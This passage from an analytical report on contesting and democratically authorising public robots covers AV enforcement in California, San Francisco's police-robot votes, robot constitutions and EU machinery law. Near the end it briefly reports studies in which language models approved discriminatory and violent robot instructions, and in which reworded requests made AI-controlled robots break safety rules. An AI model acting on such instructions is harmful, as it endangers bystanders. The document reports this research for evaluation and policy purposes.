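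Besides the operator's name, the robot should carry a phone number and a short web address that work without an app or an account. The person shouldn't have to supply the robot's number, because the company knows where all its robots were and can identify the right one from the time and place. If several companies use the street, the city could forward the report to each of them. Coco already shares data on pavement obstacles with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Fortune, 2026). This may help users avoid a fallen scooter, but it gives them no say over the robots. A button in the app for reporting a blocked route to the operator would be a modest step towards contestability.

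The report should also preserve the robot's records of the incident. Under European data protection law, people who need their personal data for a legal claim can already require a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. This right covers only data about the person who asks, so it may protect a video of the wheelchair user but not the log of the supervisor's delay.

The reviewer must be able to do more than refund a delivery. In the ramp case, they need the authority to close a route that day, order a software change and check that every robot has received it. A company employee could review the challenge first, and the challenger could appeal to a city official if the company refuses to act. The reviewer should tell the challenger what has changed, or why nothing has.

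Complaints alone are a poor guide to which routes to change, because people in some districts are more likely to report problems than people in others, an inequality that worried Amsterdam's officials. Suppose robots block ramps 40 times a month in each of two districts, and residents report 20 of these incidents in one and 4 in the other. A company that relied only on complaints would give the first district five times as much attention. Its own records of long stops would show that the problem is equally common in both.

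Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the wheelchair user little help. It entitles some people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has made a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, with the exception of critical infrastructure. Pavement delivery isn't on the list. The right also doesn't cover a machine that counts as high-risk only because AI performs one of its safety functions, since such machines fall under a different annex.

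Some people who encounter robots may still have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Subject to exceptions in other laws, it could apply if a police robot matches a passer-by's face to a watch list and officers detain that person because of the match. The right doesn't include any power to change the decision, so the person would have to challenge the detention by other means.

### California's notices of noncompliance

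California has created a formal way to challenge driverless cars, but it gives that power to police officers and emergency officials. A 2024 law, AB 1777, introduced the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" because there is no driver to fine when a driverless car runs a red light. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and its procedure for the notices took effect on 1 July.

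According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

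The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the law sets no penalty for the violation itself. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the accusation, so the regulator depends on the accused company to pass it on. That seems unwise after Cruise's incomplete reports about the pedestrian its taxi had dragged. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy would be a simple remedy.

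Leaving paper in an empty car has drawbacks too. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that somebody filmed a Waymo car driving around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windscreen. Parking tickets also show that a penalty for each offence may achieve little. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 in the city in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, an increase from about 11 a day to 21. The fines came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each. More cars will get more tickets, so the figures don't prove that the fines had no effect, but a company could easily treat such fines as a cost of doing business.

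Emergency officials can act faster. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, a measure known as geofencing. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the closure message. They must also answer officials within 30 seconds, through a dedicated phone line and a voice link in the car. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly.

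A prompt answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. A further law, SB 1246, which the governor signed in September 2026, addresses this from July 2028. A company can then be liable for up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA).

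The DMV's own power over whole fleets has had the clearest effect so far. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but the 2026 rules let it limit a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States. A regulator can thus change the behaviour of a whole fleet within days. It is unclear whether any notices of noncompliance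 contributed to the DMV's decision.

An ordinary bystander has none of these powers. If a driverless car cuts off a cyclist, the cyclist must hope an officer saw it or complain to the company or the DMV, neither of which has a deadline to reply. The notices are for traffic violations by cars, so they probably wouldn't cover a delivery robot that is legally stopped on a ramp. California could let anyone submit a report with a video, which an official would check before issuing a notice.

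### Challenging the policy

People may object to a robot even when it works as intended. During the pandemic, the police in Rotterdam used camera cars to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. They received a reprimand in December 2022 for violating privacy law, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*. The challenge concerned what the police were using the cars for, so better software would not have answered it. Similarly, the wheelchair user may object to the rule that a robot waits for people at the top of a ramp while someone is behind it, and the engineers could not answer that objection by proving that the robot followed the rule.

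Such a challenge has to reach someone who can change the rule, and it often takes a group to bring it. One person can report a blocked ramp, but an organisation of disabled people can collect cases from a whole city and pay for advice. A permit could require the company to answer such an organisation publicly and give reasons. It could also let the city change the conditions while the permit is in force, so that a justified challenge doesn't have to wait for the next contract. Serve's promised council could do similar work if the company had to respond to its advice, but it would only be a form of consultation if the company could ignore it.

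Officials may also need a way to contest policy. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports that local transport officials called for more local control over driverless cars after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. Elected bodies or voters should decide whether a city admits robots at all, but people also need to be able to challenge the rules after that decision.

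### Obstruction and abuse

If anyone can tell a robot to stop or move, some people will do it for fun, to steal the food it is delivering or to shut the service down. This objection is serious because people have already obstructed robots without any such feature. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The consequences can be worse for a taxi than for a delivery robot, since someone could trap a frightened passenger by standing in front of the car.

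A "stay there" signal adds little to this danger, because a robot that won't run into people already stops for anyone who stands in its way. A signal to move is riskier, because somebody could use it to lure a robot into an alley. Designers can address this by limiting what each request can achieve, as in this example with invented figures.

| Request | Who may make it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay there" | Anyone | The robot waits 20 seconds in a safe place, then a supervisor takes over |
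| "Let me past" | Anyone | The robot moves at most five metres and never into traffic |
| "Leave this street" | Emergency officials whose identity the company can verify | The order ends with the emergency |
| "Stop using this ramp" | Anyone may ask, and a reviewer decides | The reviewer answers within five working days |

A taxi with a passenger would need stricter rules. It should still brake for a person in its path, but a stranger's gesture shouldn't keep it waiting when the road is clear, and the passenger should be able to call for help.

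A cap on the number of requests would restrict a wheelchair user who lives on a delivery route and may need to object every day, but it might not stop a prankster who objects only once. Repeated requests should instead bring in a supervisor sooner, because a supervisor can tell harassment from a badly chosen route. The company can detect abuse by counting requests by place and time. It shouldn't identify people by their faces to do this, since many would then hesitate to object at all.

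Some people block robots in protest, rather than to damage them or get past. In October 2026 police arrested a 78-year-old retired professor who had blocked a delivery robot in a peaceful protest against the fleet in her neighbourhood, according to Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*. No gesture could have settled that dispute, because she objected to the presence of the robots and not to what this one was doing. A company may reasonably want its robot to get through, but some people will keep blocking robots if they have no other way to contest the fleet.

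## Democratic authorisation: who decides what robots may do

The retired professor whom police arrested for blocking a delivery robot objected to having the fleet in her neighbourhood at all. Even if the operator had answered her complaint within a day and shown her a flawless log, she and her neighbours would have had no say in whether the fleet could operate there. Public authorisation would give them at least an indirect say, because a body answerable to them would have to approve the fleet first.

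### Choices that individual remedies don't reach

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that holding individuals and companies to account is necessary but not enough. Experts and interest groups settle many disputes about AI among themselves, in bodies such as standards committees. The sociologist Ulrich Beck called this "subpolitics". Most affected people lack the qualifications to take part, and these bodies rarely consider whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose at all.

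Some harms also come from a system as a whole, so nobody can appeal against them. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud, but social work there remained automated and less skilled. On pavements, the harm to each person may be too small to report. If 500 robots each passed 300 people an hour for ten hours a day and delayed each of them by two seconds, the public would lose about 830 hours a day.

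Designers also decide whose time matters more. Suppose a delivery robot's planner adds one penalty point for each second of delay and *p* points for each second that the robot blocks somebody. Waiting on a ramp would take 10 seconds and block a wheelchair user throughout, for a penalty of 10 + 10*p*. A detour would take 40 seconds and block nobody, for a penalty of 40. If engineers set *p* below 3, the robot blocks the wheelchair user. If they set it above 3, the robot takes the detour and the customer waits 30 seconds longer. Engineers can test whether the software applies *p* correctly, but they cannot determine by testing what *p* should be.

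Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, would call this a hard choice. They take the term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, for whom a choice is hard when its options are on a par, meaning that they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang had a single person's decision in mind, but the paper applies the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. The groups have to deliberate before anyone can put their interests on one scale, as *p* does.

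More data would not remove the need for this. Developers could try to infer *p* from people's behaviour, but the data would not include wheelchair users who now avoid the street. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create channels for dissent, and they treat dissent as a sign that a system's specification needs to change. A protest against a robot fleet is one such sign.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons doesn't propose that the public vote on every parameter, which would be impossible. The paper distinguishes five kinds of control over technology, which apply to a delivery robot roughly as follows.

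| Kind of control | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the machine operates from moment to moment | A supervisor steers the robot off a ramp |
| Tactical | Who may use it, how and where | Which pavements are open to robots |
| Design | Technical constraints on development | The value of *p* |
| Regulatory | Which uses are allowed | Whether the police may use the robot's cameras |
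| Production | What anyone may make | Whether a company may build an armed version |

The public should mainly exercise regulatory control, sometimes tactical control, and production control only in exceptional cases such as autonomous weapons. A city council could therefore rule that robots must not block a ramp to save delivery time, and leave the engineers to find a value of *p* that complies.

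Bogiatzis-Gibbons also sets two thresholds for democratic control. The "weak" threshold covers only what governments do with AI. Citizens must know that a system exists, an elected legislature must have specifically permitted its use, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise it, so a police force could not buy a robot the way it buys word-processing software. The "strong" threshold also covers private companies and gives affected people binding power, for example through citizens' assemblies.

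### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections, the first of which is that the call has weak foundations. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out the reasoning in a form that comes down to this:

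1. Participation is costly. It takes time and money, and it may produce worse decisions.
2. A need for democratic legitimacy can justify these costs where something coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation.
3. AI creates no new coercion. It is coercive only in sectors that already were, such as the courts.
4. The pervasive effects that people attribute to AI come from the social structures around it.
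5. AI neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.
6. The costs of participation in AI therefore remain unjustified.

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive but reject the third and fourth premises. They argue that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. They also deny that anyone can separate the effects of AI from those of society, since developers build values into a system and its use then reinforces them. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) add in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that social media networks have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms.

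The broader sense of coercion seems to cover too much. Nobody can easily opt out of electricity or supermarkets either, and few people want a citizens' assembly to authorise them. But the case for democratic authorisation of robots doesn't depend on that broader sense, because a robot standing on a ramp physically stops a person in a wheelchair. Himmelreich could answer that a badly parked van also blocks the ramp, and that cities already regulate pavements.

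That answer leads to the second objection, that democratising AI duplicates existing government. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that the public had agreed to AI replacing translators. Similarly, a speed limit for pavement robots doesn't settle whether they should be on pavements at all. Somebody still has to make these choices, though an existing council might do so perfectly well.

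Himmelreich's third objection is that participation demands resources, which leads to injustice because the most marginalised people have the least time and money for it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends paying participants, recruiting from under-represented groups, spending more where the risk is higher, and comparing the expense with the cost of repairing the damage from a harmful system. Payment also matters because a disability group that checks a company's robot routes for free is doing the company's work. Wielinga and Buijsman cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares some requests for help from excluded groups to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings are accessible.

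The fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and creates new problems. Residents might, for instance, vote to keep robots off their streets and so send them all through a district that had no vote. A body responsible for the whole city could prevent this more easily than a neighbourhood meeting could.

Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it, since a popular decision can still discriminate. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gives oppressed groups effective representation would probably help, but concede that other measures might work better. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on results, follows the political theorist Iris Marion Young, for whom people live under domination if others can "determine without reciprocation the conditions of their action". On this view, a company that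 alone decides who gives way on the pavement dominates pedestrians even if it decides wisely.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People found the division fairer when they could discuss and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. This may show that having a say matters in itself, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may instead have discovered that the division was already good.

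Another common objection is that the public doesn't understand AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) answers that many of the decisions concern values, and that citizens' assemblies have reached informed conclusions on problems of similar complexity. The objection is stronger against a public vote on *p* than against a vote on whether ramps must stay clear.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more opportunities to participate. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly favours indirect democratic oversight, because participation places a heavy burden on citizens. This seems the better course for most robots. A city that licenses a fleet of delivery robots needs an open hearing and a council that can refuse the licence, but probably not a new assembly. Supporters of participation are right,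 though, that an official's power to decide is not enough if the official never consults the people who use the pavement.

### San Francisco's votes on armed police robots

California requires elected bodies to approve some police robots. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), a police force needs approval for equipment the law classes as military, including remotely piloted ground vehicles, even unarmed ones. According to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*, the force must publish a draft policy 30 days before a public hearing, and the elected body then adopts the policy as an ordinance. It may do so only if the equipment meets certain standards, including that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The City of Santa Clara's *AB-481 Law enforcement and state agencies* adds that the elected body must review the ordinance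 every year, using a report from the police, and can withdraw its approval or amend the policy.

In 2022 San Francisco's police had 17 remote-controlled robots, 12 of them working, which they used mainly for tasks such as inspecting suspected bombs. While the city was preparing the policy that the law required, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence forbidding the use of robots for force against anyone. The local news site Mission Local reported that the police struck it out and proposed to allow deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. In practice this meant attaching an explosive charge to a robot, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

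San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and the board's president, Shamann Walton, voted against it, according to Preston's press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. The police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) described deadly force by robot as a last resort.

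OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports that, after a week of protest, the board voted unanimously on 6 December to ban the practice for now and sent the question back to a committee. Gordon Mar, who had supported the policy, said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

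There was no responsibility gap here, because a senior officer would have authorised each use, another officer would have operated the robot, and both would have been answerable for the death. The city still had to decide whether its police may kill people in this way, and no inquiry after a death could have decided that. The case therefore supports the argument that individual accountability is insufficient. It also supports Himmelreich, because an ordinary elected board made the decision without any new institution. *Power to the People?* (2022), although sympathetic to participation, likewise holds that democratic institutions should decide matters that involve the coercive enforcement of law.

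The votes are weaker evidence of what residents wanted. The police chief said after the first vote that the people of San Francisco had shown "overwhelming support", and Preston said after the second that they had "spoken loud and clear" against. Neither vote measured public opinion, and those who protested may not have been typical. But the procedure required the police to put their intention in writing, where opponents could find it, and let the board reverse its decision before anyone had used the power.

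The law's definition of a robot may also become outdated. It refers to vehicles that are "remotely piloted", so it might not cover one that patrols without a pilot. In that case, a software update that made a robot more autonomous could take it outside the law. A bill that the California Legislature (2023) considered would have narrowed the definition to weaponised vehicles. Elected bodies would not then have had to vote on an unarmed robot that films a demonstration, even though its presence might deter people from attending.

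### Asking people before the robot exists

Participatory design involves affected people earlier, while engineers can still change the robot. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held three workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing, for example by leading exercises in positive psychology. The 22 participants came from groups that rarely have a say in robotics.

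| Group | Participants | What they saw | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a science festival | 6 | A short exercise with one of two small robots | An interview of about 10 minutes each |
| Women at a computer science conference | 12 | A video of such an exercise | About 40 minutes as a group |
| Researchers in the history and philosophy of science | 4 | The same video | About 40 minutes as a group |

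Everyone filled in a worksheet on six ethical issues, including physical safety, data security and equality between users. Two researchers then looked for recurring themes in the worksheets, with the help of their discussion notes. They condensed the themes into four questions for developers: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, whom it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why it should be a robot.

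The philosophy and history group would refuse a robot that shared its data with their employer, but they were more open to the same robot if a healthcare provider owned it. They feared having to "perform a type of wellness" for the company, and thought the company might use the robot to silence complaints. Improving the robot's conversation would not have met this concern, because it was about the employer's power over them. One participant also worried that once a robot exists, people assume that somebody should use it.

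The study is useful for finding such concerns but can't show how common they are. All three events took place at the University of Cambridge, and most of the people who gave their details in the second and third groups had degrees. Nobody in the study was living with such a robot or working for a company that had introduced one. To protect privacy, Axelsson and colleagues did not record the discussions, so their notes are the only record of what people said aloud.

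The participants also had no power to decide anything. In 1969 the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed consulting people without having to act on their views as tokenism. Maas and Moreno Inglés hold that real power would include the option to refuse a system altogether, which participants seldom have. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that American public agencies have become good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain them. A robot company could similarly publish thoughtful answers to the four questions and sell the robot to employers anyway.

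Someone with authority has to turn the workshop participants' concerns into rules. A legislature could prohibit employers from seeing a wellbeing robot's data, or a works council could have the right to reject the robot. Either way, participants would have identified a requirement that the engineers missed, and an accountable body would have made it binding.

### Robot constitutions

Developers also have to build public decisions into a robot's software. If the robot runs on a language model, they can write the rules in ordinary words, so a council or assembly could, in principle, draft them. A robot constitution is a set of such rules that a robot's AI model is told or trained to follow.

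Google DeepMind used a constitution in AutoRT, a system it presented in January 2024 for collecting training data with robots in its offices. A vision model described what was in front of a robot, and a language model proposed tasks and rejected those that broke the constitution's rules. The first rules were inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as not injuring a human being. More practical rules kept the robot away from people, animals and sharp objects, or stated that it had only one arm. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and a human supervisor with a physical off switch kept them in sight.

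Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind then had models write the constitutions, in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Starting from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, a model generated undesirable situations and rules to prevent them. It then revised rules to allow for cases that their first wording handled badly, a step called auto-amending. For example, a rule against handling knives might gain an exception for putting a knife away safely.

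The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can identify dangerous or undesirable actions. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people. The mismatch in the remaining cases, about one in six, does not show how often a robot would cause harm, because the researchers chose situations to test the model's judgement and most of a robot's movements in a working day require no such judgement.

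Google DeepMind's *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, which adds videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe and tests whether a model would step in. It also tests whether models stay within a particular robot's limits, such as the weight it can lift. In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 recognised risks of injury better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in written scenarios and 10% in videos. These results suggest progress in noticing physical danger, though the company built both the models and the test.

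A rule in words is also harder to check than the safety layer's formula for distance. Anyone can read the rule "Do not obstruct people", but the model's weights determine whether a robot that waits on a ramp for ten seconds counts as obstructing someone.

### Who writes the rules

In Sermanet's results, rules written by models scored higher than rules written by people, but this doesn't show that models should write the rules. The benchmark measures agreement with the judgements its makers collected. It doesn't show that the people who made those judgements were entitled to decide for everyone else, or that wheelchair users were among them.

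Public drafting has gone further with chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. Participants voted on rules and could propose their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did equally well in language and mathematics.

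The method favoured statements that people with different views could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers ranked each statement roughly by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. To take a robot example with invented figures, "A robot should not injure people" might get 98% agreement in one group and 97% in the other, for a score of 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95. "A robot should clear a ramp at once, even if deliveries are late" might get 90% and 40%, for a score of 0.36. The constitution would then include the first rule, which would change little because every manufacturer already accepts it, and probably omit the second, which would settle a real dispute. If 2% of the participants used wheelchairs, those 20 or so people would be too few to form a group of their own.

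*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) criticises similar assumptions in a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design public participation in AI. The teams tended to assume that participation must scale up, that it concerns a single model and that it should produce abstract principles that people agree on. These assumptions suit robots even less than chatbots. A delivery robot works on particular streets, and the people there may know that one ramp is the only way to a clinic. A city could therefore add local rules to a manufacturer's constitution and make compliance a condition of the permit, but it would still have to test whether the robots follow the rules.

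### Discriminatory and unlawful instructions

The law already forbids much of what a robot should never do, so those prohibitions need no new public decision. Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues examined whether language models would stay within such limits in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025).

In one set of tests, researchers gave models everyday robot tasks along with a personal characteristic of someone involved, such as nationality, religion or disability. The answers differed in ways that would amount to direct discrimination. For example, models labelled "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people. One model proposed that a robot show disgust on its face towards Christians, Muslims and Jews.

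The researchers also asked models whether various harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm, and all approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Several rated it acceptable for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or photograph someone in the shower without consent.

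The study tested only the models' answers, and no physical robot carried out the instructions. A separate safety layer might have blocked the knife, but slowly wheeling away an empty wheelchair would not have triggered it. The models date from around 2023 and 2024, the time of GPT-3.5, and are now several generations old, so current models may not fail in the same way.

The newer ASIMOV results don't settle the matter either, because that benchmark mostly concerns injuries and physical limits. A model can learn that a hot drink is dangerous for a child and still treat people differently because of their religion. Deliberate attacks are another problem. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people worded requests so that AI-controlled robots would break their safety rules and deliberately collide with humans or set off explosives. Before a city relies on a robot's constitution, it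 should have someone test the exact version that will run on its streets with Hundt's instructions, both stated directly and disguised.

### A traceable robot and a state that nobody can question

Authorisation is easiest to distinguish from the other safeguards in an extreme hypothetical case. A government uses patrol robots to keep people out of a city's main square. Each robot displays a number, and a public register names the officer in charge of it. A hash chain protects the logs. An officer approves every use of force and can stop the robot at any time. If someone asks why they can't pass, the robot truthfully says that Order 12 has closed the square.

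A hypothetical country holds no competitive elections. Its courts don't hear complaints about government orders, and people who criticise an order in public lose their jobs. A robot breaks a woman's arm as she crosses a closed square. Within an hour she knows which officer approved the robot's action and under which order, but she can't ask anyone why the square is closed.

There is some accountability here by Bovens's definition, because the officer must explain the decision to the ministry, which can judge and punish. The officer also has meaningful human control, since the robot responds to the ministry's reasons and its actions can be traced to someone who understands it. But there is no contestability or public authorisation.

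One could argue that this serves a democratic value because the log protects people from abuses the ministry has not ordered. An officer who beats people for money would be caught, and the woman might receive compensation if the robot had broken the ministry's own rules. People living there could reasonably prefer traceable robots to anonymous ones. But the protection would last only as long as it suited the ministry, and they could not insist on it.

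The records might also outlast the government. After East Germany collapsed, a 1991 law let people see the files that the secret police had kept on them. A court could one day use the robot's log to convict whoever wrote Order 12. This is a good reason to keep copies of the hashes abroad, although the ministry can still switch the recorders off. Until such a court exists, the log does not make the government accountable to citizens.

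The same log also strengthens the government. A human guard might let the woman through and say nothing, but an officer who orders a robot to do so leaves a record. Governments have always depended on many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could make the powerful less dependent on human labour and might even help someone carry out a coup. A robot that obeys perfectly and records everything removes an informal check on power, which may have protected citizens who had no formal one.

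So the robot serves no democratic value for the woman in the square. The accountability and oversight are real, but they only let the ministry check its own subordinates. Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for democratic control, and here it may even help to intimidate people by showing them how completely the state is in command. A court that could hear the woman's case and cancel Order 12 would do more for her than any improvement to the recorder, even if the robot's log were incomplete.

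The same arrangement can exist on a smaller scale in a democracy. A police force may keep excellent records of its robots that only the police can read, under a policy that no elected body has approved. Officers would answer to their chief for every movement the robots made. Residents would be in much the same position as the woman in the square, except that they could vote for a council that would change the policy.

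## Legal duties and audits that reach the design stage

Product law affects how robots are designed because a manufacturer has to comply before selling the first machine. A city council can refuse a delivery fleet a permit, but it rarely has the engineers or the legal power to redesign the robots. Product law also covers robots that no council votes on, such as factory arms and care robots that families buy.

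### How a legal requirement becomes a design decision

EU product law sets essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve and let the manufacturer choose the technique. For most robots, these requirements are in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks and remove them through the design as far as possible, then use guards and sensors against the remaining risks, and use warnings only for the dangers that are still left. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a warning sticker for a joint that crushes fingers if a differently shaped joint would avoid the danger.

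Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must send information to a remote supervisor, who may use this link only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This rule does not require an explanation for the wheelchair user on the ramp, who is not an operator, but the regulation does protect anyone in a machine's danger zone from injury.

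Technical standards supply the detail behind the legal requirements. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use other methods if they show that these work equally well. Standards committees therefore do much of the real decision-making, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons criticises as "subpolitics". The committees haven't finished standards for some robots. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) notes that no published type C standard, which is written for one kind of machine, covers industrial mobile robots that must keep their balance.

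The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment. For most machines it does this alone, by compiling a technical file, signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark. An independent organisation called a notified body must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. After launch, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file, test the machine and order a recall.

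In the ramp case, the most important document is the risk assessment in that file. If it doesn't mention that a stationary robot could keep someone in the road, an authority can ask the manufacturer why nobody considered this. But an authority will rarely open the file before something goes wrong. The regulation is also modest. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* calls it a "limited and conservative" response to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots, which was part of a broader plan covering public spaces, hospitals and care homes.

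### The EU moves machinery within the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with AI inside other products through Annex I, a list of product laws. For products covered by Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law has to incorporate the requirements.

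Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to Section B. The regulation was published on 24 July and has been in force since 27 July. Recital 42 of its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that applying both laws to the same machine "might lead to overlaps" and that the level of protection should stay consistent with the AI Act.

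To achieve this, a new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. It must do so by delegated act, a measure with which the Commission changes details of a law under powers that the legislators have given it. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect these parts of the AI Act:

| AI Act | Subject | Possible meaning for a delivery robot |
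|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security | The training images include people in wheelchairs, seen from behind and at night |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Somebody has to approve each new version of the software |
| Article 19 | Keeping the logs | The manufacturer keeps the logs that are under its control |
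| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | The manufacturer collects data on how its robots behave on real streets |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | The manufacturer tells an authority that a robot has seriously injured someone |

The word "reflect" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period, but neither can amend it.

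The move will create a gap in time only if the Commission is late, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, and they would not have applied to machinery any earlier. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that they meet the corresponding requirements.

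The new requirements will cover only some of a robot's software. A system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A delivery robot's pedestrian detector is a safety component. Its route planner might not be, because the company can describe it as an efficiency tool and it didn't fail on the ramp.

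AI in a product is high-risk under the Act only if the product needs an assessment by an independent body. For machine learning, that depends on what "self-evolving behaviour" means. If a network that developers train once and then freeze doesn't count as self-evolving, the pedestrian detector in many robots may be exempt from both the independent assessment and the new requirements. The Commission could help bystanders a great deal by stating clearly whether such networks count.

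### Robots that stay under the AI Act

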